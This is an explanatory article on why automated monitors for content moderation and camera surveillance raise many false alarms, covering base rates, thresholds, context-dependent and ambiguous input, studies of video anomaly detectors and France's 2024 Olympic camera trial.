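# Why AI monitoring systems struggle with context, ambiguity and deliberately misleading input

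## How does an automated monitor decide, and why are so many of its alarms false?

An automated monitor is a computer system that scans a stream of items, such as posts, messages, images or video frames, and flags some for action or review. Social media companies use monitors for content moderation, which means enforcing their rules on what people may post. Schools and police forces connect them to surveillance cameras, and computer security teams run them on network traffic. The main reason for using monitors is the volume of material. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, people post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, far more than the company's thousands of reviewers could look at. Software therefore removes most of the violating posts automatically and sends other suspicious ones to review teams. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from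 March 2026, describes a phased move to enforcement that relies on AI first, while people still write the policies and make the most complex decisions.

A monitor's error is either a false alarm, when it flags a harmless item, or a miss, when it doesn't flag a harmful one. Both errors become more common when the right verdict depends on facts outside the item, when the evidence is unclear, or when someone has shaped the input to mislead the monitor. Even without these difficulties, a monitor with low error rates will raise mostly false alarms if harmful items are rare enough.

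### From input to action

Most monitors take in an item, compute a score that should rise with the chance that the item is harmful, and compare the score with a threshold. Depending on the result, they act automatically, refer the item to a person, or do nothing.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta use a large language model (LLM), a general model trained on text, to assess a social media post such as "You're dead tonight". The system combines an instruction, the written policy and the post into one prompt, which can also include the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model writes out its reasoning and then a label, and the probability of the label "violation" serves as the score. Engineers use a separate set of labelled posts to choose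 a threshold for the score that meets their target for acceptable errors.

The probability comes from a number that the model computes for each possible next word. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a working system that screens images and their accompanying text for low quality, gives the formula. If the model assigns *y* to "yes" and *n* to "no", the score is e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*). Equal values give 0.5, and a "yes" value 2 higher than the "no" value gives 0.88.

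*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a detector built for an audit of camera monitoring. An image network turns each video frame into a list of numbers, and the detector compares that list with the lists for frames from footage in which nothing unusual happens. The score is one minus the average similarity to the five closest normal frames. A cyclist on a path where the earlier footage showed only pedestrians should therefore get a high score, even though the cyclist may be no danger to anyone. Rashidi points out that such a detector measures rarity rather than threat.

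Operators use thresholds in different ways. PinSieve automatically passes items below the threshold and sends the rest to a person, and people later audit a sample of the passed items. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, propose two thresholds. The system accepts items below the lower one, rejects items above the upper one, and refers those in between to a person. At Meta, referred posts join an individual reviewer's queue, according to the company's *How review teams work*. Outsiders can see signs of this division between software and people in how long decisions take. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined how soon the social network Bluesky attached moderation labels to posts. Some labels appeared at scale within seconds, which suggests that software applied them. Others took hours or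 days, which suggests that people were heavily involved.

### Keyword filters, trained classifiers and written policies

The oldest automated monitors check content against a list. A keyword filter flags any post that contains a listed word, and an image filter compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of banned files. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Common Automation Models* recommends lists for simple, clear rules because they are cheap and easy to scale. However, *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) notes that small changes in spelling defeat them. Keyword filters also raise false alarms, even on phrases that seem impossible to misread. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of a full day of public Twitter traffic, 375 million tweets,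 for nine explicit calls to kill members of a protected group. The search found 90 matches, but when the researchers read them, only 5 were real cases of violent hate speech.

A trained classifier learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled as violating or harmless. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores match the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, the classifier never receives the policy itself. It has to infer the policy from what the violating posts have in common and how they differ from the harmless ones, and it must be retrained when the policy changes. Many camera systems work the same way, using labelled pictures of weapons or other objects instead of posts.

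An LLM can take the policy as text, so a moderation team can change the rules by editing the prompt, without waiting for new training data. But Palla and colleagues review experiments in which a model's performance shifted when bullet points replaced paragraphs, or when capital letters and spacing changed. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its own policy-reading model, which also needs more time and computing power. OpenAI's internal system therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and applies the slower model to the material they select.

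Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, compared the approaches on online comments that human raters had marked for toxicity. He scored each by AUC, the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. On 142,658 comments, a word list reached 0.71 and a cheap commercial model with no training for the task reached 0.79. A simple classifier trained on comments from the same collection reached 0.91. Fourteen leading LLMs scored between 0.84 and 0.91 on a sample of only 56 comments, too few to rank most of them. The trained classifier benefited from labels that came from the same source as the test, an advantage that shrinks when the language or the policy changes.

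### Context-dependent, ambiguous and misleading input

Context means facts outside the flagged words or object that change the right verdict, such as the speaker, the place, the conversation or the purpose. "You're dead tonight" is a threat from a stranger but a joke between friends about to play a video game. In a harder case from TSPA, a human rights group may upload footage to document a war crime, and a terrorist organisation may upload the same footage as propaganda. The two files can be identical, so analysing the images alone cannot tell the two uploads apart.

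Input is ambiguous when the available evidence fits more than one verdict and nobody intended it to. In another of TSPA's examples, Facebook's software once mistook a picture of onions for nude body parts. A person would have seen vegetables, but object detection works from general characteristics such as shape and colour, which fitted both onions and body parts. A gun detector in a school has the same difficulty with a small dark object in someone's hand, several metres from the camera. Other input is ambiguous to people as well. In Yadav's data, the human raters disagreed about sarcastic comments and coded insults.

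Misleading input is designed to make a monitor misclassify it. TSPA describes uploaders who add a border or random noise to a banned image, or slightly change the pitch of a recording, so that the fingerprint no longer matches but people still recognise the content. An attacker can also craft a harmless picture whose fingerprint matches a banned one's and trick other users into posting it, who may then be penalised.

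The categories can overlap. A dealer who advertises drugs with an innocent-looking emoji is misleading the monitor, and a reviewer may need the rest of the conversation to recognize the deception.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor scans 100,000 posts, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful (the base rate). That makes 100 harmful posts and 99,900 harmless ones. The monitor flags 75 of the harmful posts and 1% of the harmless ones. Because there are so many harmless posts, that 1% produces 999 false alarms. Only 75 of the 1,074 alarms are true, so a reviewer who opens a flagged post has about a 7% chance of finding a harmful one.

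Bayes' rule gives the general result. It states that the probability that a post is harmful, given that the monitor flagged it, equals

P(flag | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(flag).

A flag can arise from a harmful post or from a harmless one, so P(flag) is the sum of the two routes. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for the share of harmful posts that the monitor flags (recall) and *f* for the share of harmless posts that it flags (the false-alarm rate). Then

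precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*) = 0.00075 / (0.00075 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.07.

When harmful items are rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is close to 1, so precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful posts would have a precision of only 9%. To make half of the alarms true at 75% recall, its builders would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.075%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate is also the limiting factor in the performance of systems that watch computer networks.

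The same monitor can thus be much more precise in one place than in another. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, its precision is 48%. If 0.1% are attacks, the formula above gives 8%. Real base rates are often about this low. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets for Tonneau and colleagues, who estimated that, on average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

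*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites Yang and colleagues, who counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at a working computer security centre. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were attack attempts that failed. The largest group, 49%, were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business explanation. In those cases the detection rule worked as intended, but the data it examined did not include the explanation. The queue filled with unhelpful alarms both because true attacks were rare and because the rules lacked this context.

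### What the common measures show and hide

The table gives the usual measures with their values for the 100,000 posts.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all items that are truly harmful | 0.1% |
| Recall | Share of harmful items that the monitor flags | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless items that the monitor flags | 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are truly harmful | 7% |
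| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 1 | 0.13 |
| AUC | Chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one | 0.98, if the scores follow bell curves |

Overall accuracy is of little use here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% of posts correctly, while the monitor in the example classifies 99.0% correctly.

AUC has a less obvious defect. It compares one harmful item with one harmless item, so it does not change with the base rate, and it summarises all possible thresholds, although an operator has to use one. In Rashidi's audit, the camera detectors had an average AUC of 0.70 on footage from the collection that supplied their normal frames. To catch 90% of the anomalous frames, they needed a threshold so low that they raised a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames. When Rashidi included tests on other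 collections, the median rose to 31,931. These detectors were deliberately plain, and a working system would merge neighbouring frames into one alarm, but merging would not fix a detector that flags most frames. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) finds that the major validation studies of the risk scores courts use before trial typically give AUC but rarely give precision at the threshold in use.

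All of these measures assume that each item has a correct label, and people supply the labels. Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Its formula is (*o* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *o* is the observed share of agreement and *c* is the share expected by chance. The correction matters for rare categories, because two judges who each flagged 1% of posts at random would still agree on 98% of them. When Tonneau's annotators marked tweets as scams, their raw agreement exceeded 97%, but a version of kappa for more than two judges averaged only 0.25 across languages. For the choice between hateful, offensive and neutral, it was 0.50, which researchers usually call moderate. Some of a monitor's measured errors on such material are cases where the human label is open to dispute.

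### Overlapping scores and the limits of the threshold

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of work on radar, describes how unclear evidence affects a monitor's decisions. The theory can model the scores of all harmless posts as one bell curve and the scores of all harmful posts as another, equally wide but further to the right. The distance between the two means in standard deviations, called *d* here, measures how well the score separates harmful posts from harmless ones.

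A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. Recall is the share of the harmful curve above that threshold, or 1 − Φ(2.33 − *d*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. With *d* = 3, the threshold is 0.67 standard deviations below the harmful mean and recall is 75%, as in the example above. If the posts are more ambiguous and *d* falls to 1.5, the threshold is 0.83 standard deviations above the harmful mean. Recall drops to 20% while the 999 false alarms remain, so precision drops to 2%. AUC falls only from 0.98 to 0.86, which would still be a good result for many published detectors.

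The operator can move the threshold, with these results for 100,000 posts of which 100 are harmful:

| Distance between means | False-alarm rate | True alarms | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 75 | 25 | 999 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 46 | 54 | 100 | 32% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 20 | 80 | 999 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 6 | 94 | 100 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 75 | 25 | about 20,400 | 0.4% |

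A stricter threshold improves precision but misses more harmful posts, while a looser one catches more of them but adds thousands of false alarms. No threshold avoids both problems, because the scores of harmful and harmless posts overlap. A recall figure therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which uses the same bell-curve model for checking work for errors, notes that a checker who rejected everything would detect every error. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) lists the trade-off among the open problems of camera monitoring. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) considers the strict end of the trade-off, using systems that flag a person once enough attributes match a profile. Precision can approach 100% as the required number of matches grows, but the system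 then flags almost nobody.

Missing context and deception both make harmful and harmless uploads harder to separate by score. When a human rights group and a terrorist organisation upload the same file, a monitor that analyses only the file must give both uploads the same score, so no threshold can separate them. A person who alters a banned image deliberately lowers its score, so recall measured on ordinary harmful images will overstate how many of that person's harmful uploads the monitor catches.

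Real hate speech detectors behave much as the model predicts. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which any classifier combined high precision with high recall. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded, caught much of the hate speech only with very low precision. Much of the overlap in scores came from posts that were offensive but not hateful, which made up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by score. The scores can still help reviewers decide where to look, since about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2%. By rough calculation, 4 or 5 in every 100 tweets in that group would be hateful, compared with 3 in every 1,000 overall, which is still far too few to justify automatic removal.

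The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the score is a true probability, Yadav's rule is that the monitor should remove a post when the probability of harm exceeds *W* / (*W* + *M*), where *W* is how bad a wrongful removal is and *M* is how bad a miss is. The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad. The rule fails when the score is not a true probability. In Yadav's test, when the cheap commercial model gave a 97% probability that a comment was toxic, on average only 49% of human raters had called it toxic.

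Referral has a related weakness, because a scheme with two thresholds works only if the doubtful items land between them. In Yadav's test, the commercial model's confidence had almost no correlation with disagreement among the raters. It gave one sarcastic comment a score of 0.96 although only 30% of raters had called it toxic, so the comment would have bypassed review. Specialist toxicity classifiers did better, with confidence that followed the disagreement. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in LLMs that reason before they answer. The reasoning usually contains the conclusion already, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 by the time the model produces its label. To fix this, they have the model answer the same case several times and average the results, which spreads the scores out again but takes more computing.

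## Why can the same action be normal on one camera and alarming on another?

A fight in a boxing ring is normal, but a fight among the spectators is a reason to send security guards. *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate a weakness of recent camera monitors. They tend to flag both fights because they respond to the action and take little account of where it happens.

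Video anomaly detection is the branch of computer vision that tries to find activity in footage that departs from what is normal. Sometimes the picture itself shows what is normal, as when a fight takes place in a boxing ring. Sometimes what is normal depends on local habits, such as where people park, which nobody could know without watching that camera's footage for a while. It can also depend on something no camera records, such as whether two people agreed to fight. Monitoring systems fail for a different reason in each case.

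### When the monitor discards the surroundings

Most image monitors work in two stages, like the detector in Rashidi's audit. The first turns the picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the second computes the score from it. If the first stage removes the difference between two scenes, the second cannot restore it. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Stricker and Rambach, 2026) states this as a non-identifiability result, meaning that the representation does not determine the right label.

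Take a subject *a*, such as a runner, and two contexts *c* and *c*′, such as a running track and a motorway. Write *g*(*a*, *c*) for the image of the runner on the track, and *h*(*a*, *c*) for its correct label, which is 0 for normal and 1 for anomalous. Let φ be the function that turns an image into its representation and ψ the decision rule that follows. The detector's verdict on an image *x* is then *f*(*x*) = ψ(φ(*x*)). The proposition is:

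If φ(*g*(*a*, *c*)) = φ(*g*(*a*, *c*′)) but *h*(*a*, *c*) ≠ *h*(*a*, *c*′), then *f* cannot be correct on both images.

To prove this, let *x* and *x*′ be the two images. Their representations are equal, and ψ always gives the same output for the same input, so *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′). If the detector were correct on both images, *f*(*x*) would equal *h*(*a*, *c*) and *f*(*x*′) would equal *h*(*a*, *c*′). The two correct labels would then be equal, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

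The result holds for any decision rule, including a very large neural network, and at any threshold. Unlike the two identical uploads of war footage, these images differ, but the monitor's first stage removes the difference.

The proposition describes what follows if a network maps two scenes to the same point, but it doesn't show that any real network does this. It doesn't apply to a representation that keeps subject and context separate. Mishra and colleagues argue that a correct detector must encode the two separately, but their proof doesn't require this. A single representation of the whole image is enough if it maps the runner on the track and the runner on the motorway to different points and the decision rule can distinguish them.

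Experiments are therefore needed to show how close real networks come to merging such scenes. Mishra and colleagues examined CLIP, a widely used network that learned to match pictures with captions. They argue that this training encourages the network to focus on the main subject and neglect the background, because the subject is usually enough to identify the caption. To test this, they collected 1,026 real photographs in 15 categories, such as parked cars, sofas and people running. The subject was in an ordinary place in 547 of them and an incongruous one in 479.

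CLIP without any adaptation reached an AUC of 0.41, worse than guessing. The researchers also retrained six anomaly detectors built on CLIP for the task, and these scored between 0.45 and 0.62. If CLIP had placed the normal and incongruous scenes at exactly the same points, every score would have tied and the AUC would have been 0.5. Because 0.41 is clearly below that, some trace of the difference must have survived, and the scoring used it backwards. The scenes were hard to separate, but CLIP had not merged them in the strict sense that the proposition requires.

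The researchers' method, CC-CLIP, keeps CLIP unchanged and adds three small branches, one each for the subject, the surroundings and the whole scene. A training penalty discourages the branches from becoming alike. The method scored 0.80, but only 0.73 without the penalty, and no single branch scored above 0.63. These results support the idea that separating subject from surroundings helps.

The comparison with general models is less conclusive. Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text), scored 0.73 with no training for the task. The researchers asked it to rate how normal each scene was from 0 to 10. When they asked how "typical" the scene was instead, it scored 0.70. CC-CLIP, by contrast, had learned from 23,000 labelled synthetic images in the same 15 categories. The test included only two general models, both tiny by current standards, so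 it does not show how well the largest ones would do.

CC-CLIP's results also varied by category, from 0.96 for shopping trolleys to 0.71 for people running. One of its false alarms was a tent on the roof of an off-road vehicle, which is common among campers but was apparently missing from the training images. Mishra and colleagues warn that ideas of what belongs where differ between cultures and regions, so a detector may raise more false alarms in places that its training images represent poorly.

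### When each place has its own rules

Even if a monitor represented the surroundings perfectly, it could still miss the local rule. Mumcu and colleagues give the example of a scene where people often walk on the grass in one area and never in another. Both areas are grass, so the monitor cannot use general knowledge about people and grass to tell a normal walk from an abnormal one. The same problem arises on a street where drivers park along some stretches of the kerb but not others. A monitor can learn such a pattern only by watching that particular scene.

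Benchmarks differ in whether they test how an action's meaning depends on where it happens. UCF-Crime is a large collection of surveillance videos from many unrelated places. It covers 13 kinds of event that are abnormal almost anywhere, including burglary, fighting, arson and road accidents. StreetScene shows a single street, and its anomalies include jaywalking and illegal parking. Mumcu and colleagues compared methods on both, using AUC calculated over individual frames.

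| Method | What it learns from | UCF-Crime | StreetScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADTree | No training for the task | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| EventVAD | No training for the task | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| LAVAD | No training for the task | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| VERA | Videos labelled only as a whole | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Contextual GMM | Normal footage of the same scene | No result | 0.67 |
| MLLM-EVAD | Normal footage of the same scene | No result | 0.67 |

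The first three methods use existing general models without further training. They scored 0.80 or more on the mixed crime videos, but on the street footage their scores were close to chance. The methods trained on ordinary footage of that street did better, although 0.67 is still a modest score.

VERA's score of 0.00 comes largely from the form of its output. VERA gives each frame a yes or a no, and it labeled every StreetScene frame normal. Because all the frames had the same score, no threshold could catch an anomaly without flagging the entire video. Mumcu and colleagues' calculation gives an area of zero in that case, but the same output would score 0.5 under the common convention that a tie counts as half a success. The 0.00 therefore does not mean that VERA ranked the frames backwards. VERA raised no false alarms but missed every anomaly, which makes it useless on this street.

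Mumcu and colleagues propose that these systems recognise familiar kinds of action instead of learning what is normal in one place. The training data for large general models includes a great many examples of fires, fights and burglaries. Methods like VERA then learn from videos with labels such as "contains an anomaly", which do not specify when or where in the picture the anomaly occurs, and researchers usually test them on the same categories. A system can therefore do well by recognising a burglary, without learning that cars do not normally stop beside a particular hydrant.

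VERA provides the best evidence for this explanation. Its training included all the anomalous videos from the StreetScene test set, and therefore every kind of anomaly there, yet it detected none. The rest of the evidence is weaker. The UCF-Crime scores come from the methods' original papers, and neither scene-specific method has a UCF-Crime score in the comparison. Some of the drop between the two columns may be because StreetScene is harder. The comparison within StreetScene, 0.67 against 0.56 at best, avoids that problem but covers a single street. Mumcu and colleagues developed MLLM-EVAD themselves, and one of them helped create StreetScene. They present the boxing match as an illustration and do not count how often detectors flag it.

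Researchers have concentrated on general methods. Mumcu and colleagues found 46 papers on video anomaly detection at major conferences in 2024 and 2025. None built a model of what is normal at each location within a scene, and 16 relied on what an LLM had already learned about what is normal. Only 5 checked whether the detector had found the right part of the picture, which matters to an operator working out why a crowded scene triggered an alarm.

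Mumcu and colleagues acknowledge that the general approach has practical advantages. A general model does not need retraining for each camera, and it can detect falls, fights and burglaries in places that were not in its training data. An organisation with thousands of cameras may reasonably prefer one general model to thousands of separate models that each need new footage whenever the scene changes.

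### Newer vision-language methods

Two methods from later in 2026 are designed to help general models use context better. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, July 2026) splits the task among three branches. The first uses three frames to describe the place, the time of day and what usually happens in such a setting. The second draws coloured boxes around moving objects to make their behaviour easier to follow, and the third summarises the order of events. The method then combines the three branches' scores.

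On UCF-Crime, this raised the AUC for whole videos to 0.93, from 0.88 when the same model judged the video directly. On a second collection, UBnormal, the AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.72. In one example, the direct model raised a false alarm when the brightness suddenly increased. The branch that had described the scene as a car park at night, with vehicles coming and going, correctly classified it as normal.

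This is progress on context that is visible in the picture, and this kind of method might well handle the boxing ring. But Kim and colleagues' system describes a typical car park from general knowledge. It uses no earlier footage of the car park it is monitoring, so it cannot learn which corner drivers there always leave empty. Its score of 0.93 is not comparable with the UCF-Crime scores in the table, because those are calculated on individual frames rather than whole videos. When the system had to give a yes or no for each UBnormal video based on 32 frames, it caught only 30% of the abnormal videos, even though a "yes" from any one branch was enough to flag a video.

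In *Cog-VADU* (October 2026), Wani, Atito and colleagues discuss the difficulty of telling staged wrestling from real violence, almost the same problem that Mumcu and colleagues name. Their prompt makes a vision-language model observe, describe, reason and assess severity before it scores a clip, and the model's account of each clip is passed on to the next. On UCF-Crime, the first stage of the system scored 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a one-line request to describe the scene and rate it. The full system scored 0.81 on UCF-Crime and 0.90 on XD-Violence, another collection of mixed videos.

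However, the prompt also contains a list of anomaly categories with short definitions. That makes the system better at recognising known kinds of event, which is what Mumcu and colleagues criticise. Wani and colleagues used clips from three older collections, each with its own fixed setting, but only for multiple-choice questions. The system answered 73% of them correctly on Avenue, 57% on Ped1 and 72% on Ped2. According to Mumcu and colleagues, those collections contain very few anomalies that depend on location anyway.

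Wani and colleagues' results also show how much a benchmark score depends on what annotators count as an anomaly. The original UCF-Crime labels often cover a gunshot but not the people collapsing afterwards. When the researchers relabelled the videos to include such consequences, the number of frames marked anomalous grew by 39% and their system's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.86, with no change to the system.

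Both methods may reduce errors where the picture and common knowledge are enough, but the objection about local rules still applies because neither method learns what is normal for a particular camera.

### When the deciding fact never reaches the camera

If a sparring bout and an assault look the same, a monitor cannot determine from the picture alone whether the two people agreed to spar, even with years of footage from that gym. This limit is simpler than the non-identifiability result and harder to overcome, because a better representation does not help.

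Suppose that a group of clips are indistinguishable to the monitor, and that a share *p* of them show something harmful. If the monitor flags all of them, it is wrong about the harmless ones, a share of 1 − *p*. If it flags none, it is wrong about the harmful ones, a share of *p*. If it flags a random fraction, its error rate lies somewhere between those two figures. The lowest possible error rate is therefore

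min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

Suppose 70% of the fights in a gym are sparring and 30% are assaults, so *p* = 0.3. Out of 1,000 fights that look alike, a monitor that flags them all makes 700 errors, and one that flags none makes 300. No monitor, however powerful, can have an error rate below 30% on these clips. The rule with the fewest errors is never to raise an alarm, which misses every assault.

An operator might prefer more errors if they are less serious. By the rule for weighing errors in Yadav's work, flagging becomes worthwhile once a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm (0.7 divided by 0.3). The monitor should then flag every fight, and 70% of its alarms will be false. Weighing the errors differently changes which ones the gym gets, but it doesn't add information about the fights.

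Visible clues such as gloves, headgear or a watching coach add information. They would move many clips into a group where *p* is close to 0, and the limit would then apply separately within each group. Facts from outside the picture can also help. Suppose the monitor receives the gym's timetable, and that 95% of sparring but only 10% of assaults happen during scheduled classes. Of the 1,000 fights, 665 sparring bouts and 30 assaults fall within class hours, and 35 bouts and 270 assaults fall outside them. A monitor that flags only the fights outside class hours misses 30 assaults and raises 35 false alarms, which cuts the error rate from 30% to 6.5%.

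*Context-Aware Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in Surveillance* (Khan, Hasan and Justice, 2025) proposes a system in which one part processes the video and another receives the time, the day or a description of the scene as text. The system treats a poor match between the two as a sign of an anomaly, for example when people appear in a restricted area at an odd hour. This only works if somebody supplies the right facts. A gym's timetable won't show that today's class has moved to the evening. A person watching the same clip with no other information would face the same limit, but could telephone the gym.

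### The French trial at the 2024 Olympics

France tested behaviour-detecting cameras at public events in 2024, including the Olympic and Paralympic Games. A law of May 2023 allowed software to analyse live footage and alert staff, who then decided whether to act. The users were the Paris police, the national railway company SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP and the city of Cannes. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators, which helps explain the interest in automation.

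The Comité d'évaluation's official assessment, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), found that performance varied greatly with the type of event. The table gives the clearest counts and the precision calculated from them.

| Type of event | User and period | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense crowd | RATP, Olympics | 305 | 41 | 88% |
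| Entry to a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,222 | 324 | 79% |
| Entry to a forbidden area | SNCF, six events | 660 | 233 | 74% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 206 | 423 | 33% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 42 | 151 | 22% |

The Paris police recorded similar results for dense crowds during the Paralympics, with 401 detections and 42 false alarms. They also recorded 21 detections of people or vehicles going the wrong way, with no false alarms. They recorded 7 detections and 3 false alarms for fires, and 2 detections and no false alarms for sudden crowd movements, but the numbers for these two categories are too small to support any conclusion.

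The pattern fits the distinction between general knowledge and local rules. Staff supplied the local rules by marking a detection zone on each camera's image for forbidden areas and setting a density limit for crowds. The software only had to find people and check their position or count them. Even so, a passenger standing on a platform could set off an alarm, because in a flat image the head and torso may appear to be over the tracks. If someone knocked a camera or moved it during maintenance, the zone no longer matched the place, and staff had to recalibrate.

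Abandoned objects are harder to detect, because whether a bag is abandoned depends on its owner. The software could not identify individuals, so it might treat a bag as attended because a stranger had walked past, or as abandoned because the owner was sitting down, partly hidden or just outside the frame. During the Olympics, 168 of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alarms were false. Station furniture caused 94 of these, and puddles, reflections and lighting caused another 35. The software also sometimes mistook seated or motionless people, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects.

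The committee called the results for detecting falls and fires very unsatisfactory. A camera monitor has to distinguish someone who has fallen from someone who has chosen to lie down. The software tested by the Paris police failed at the earlier step of identifying a person. It confused people with any object of similar size, and the police dropped the function before the Games. In Cannes the software once mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. Fire detection reacted to headlights, flashing lights, illuminated signs and the glint of fountains at sunrise and sunset.

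Even a correct alarm could be useless. The committee separates technical false alarms, where the software misreads the picture, from operational ones, where it correctly reports something of no interest, such as authorised staff on the tracks. The precision figures in the table count operational false alarms as correct. Of SNCF's 102 technically correct abandoned-object alarms during the Olympics, 81 were for cleaning or maintenance equipment, which left 21 useful alarms out of 270, or 8%. RATP's software raised 2,085 alarms of the three types in the table during the Games, and RATP classed only 14 of them, fewer than 1 in 100, as operationally relevant. The numbers were low partly because the Olympic sites and stations were already full of police and security staff, who could deal with many situations themselves.

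The most extreme result came from the Cannes Film Festival, where 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days, about two a minute. Municipal police officers, working one to a shift, dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to intervene. Results improved at later events in Cannes, after the city chose better-placed cameras, adjusted the settings and raised the threshold for an alarm.

A higher threshold can also hide misses, which the trial rarely measured. To count them, someone would have had to watch all the footage, or a sample of it, and compare what they saw with the software's alarms. Some settings were so strict that they ruled out most alarms in advance. RATP set the speed for a "crowd movement" so high that the software reported none during the Olympics. At one rowing venue, the software detected two police patrols entering a restricted zone. The police checked whether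 it had missed any others only because the committee asked them to, and they found that it had not. The figures are therefore much better evidence of precision than of recall.

The French Senate concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and noted that all four users had welcomed the technology. In the summer of 2026, France's Constitutional Council upheld almost all of a new security law, RIPOST. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group critical of the law, lists algorithmic video surveillance among its main measures.

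## Why do moderation systems misread slurs, jokes and reports of abuse?

A slur can be an attack, part of a complaint about an attack, or a greeting between friends who belong to the group it usually insults. The right verdict depends on the context, and sometimes on a fact that the post doesn't contain, such as who wrote it.

Moderation systems often flag slurs, jokes and reports of abuse alike, mainly because of shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a simple feature that happened to predict the labels in its training data. The presence of a slur predicts harm well in most collections of labelled posts, but badly among people who use the word affectionately or quote it when they report abuse.

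### How a word becomes a shortcut

Training rewards a classifier for matching the labels, regardless of how it does so. For example, Naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers, multiplies together the weights of the words in a post. A word's weight is its frequency in harmful training posts divided by its frequency in harmless ones. Suppose that half of the training posts are harmful, and that a slur occurs in 10% of the harmful posts and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The slur's weight is 20, so the classifier gives a post containing it odds of 20 to 1 of being harmful, or a probability of 95%. If the post also contains "love", which occurs in 2% of harmful posts and 6% of harmless ones, the odds fall to 6.7 to 1, so an affectionate message containing both words still gets a probability of 87%.

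A neural network takes word order into account and can learn that a slur in a friendly message is harmless, but it needs enough correctly labelled friendly examples, which training data often lacks. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) combined ten collections of posts that people had labelled. In the combined data, 98% of the 36,050 Reddit comments from one collection are labelled unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every one of them would be right 98% of the time. The comments labelled unsafe include slurs used in a non-derogatory way and words with a harmless second meaning. Another collection includes a tweet reporting tear gas fired at a crowd that was calling for peace, which is also labelled unsafe. A classifier trained on such labels is rewarded for flagging a word even when the post is harmless.

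Other shortcuts come from the way researchers gather posts. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) mentions a widely used collection in which one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier could do well on it by recognising one person's style or favourite subjects. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) points out that the usual test can hide this weakness. Researchers typically test a classifier on posts set aside from the same collection, where the same shortcut works.

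### Dialect, quotation and negation

Some of the early evidence concerned dialect. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Maarten Sap and others, who found that features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than features of white-aligned English. A classifier that learns this association can penalise people for their dialect, whatever they mean. Human labellers can introduce such biases, which the classifier then learns in training. Researchers have since developed ways to reduce them, but *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) still describes bias against marginalised communities and dialects as a known fault of LLMs.

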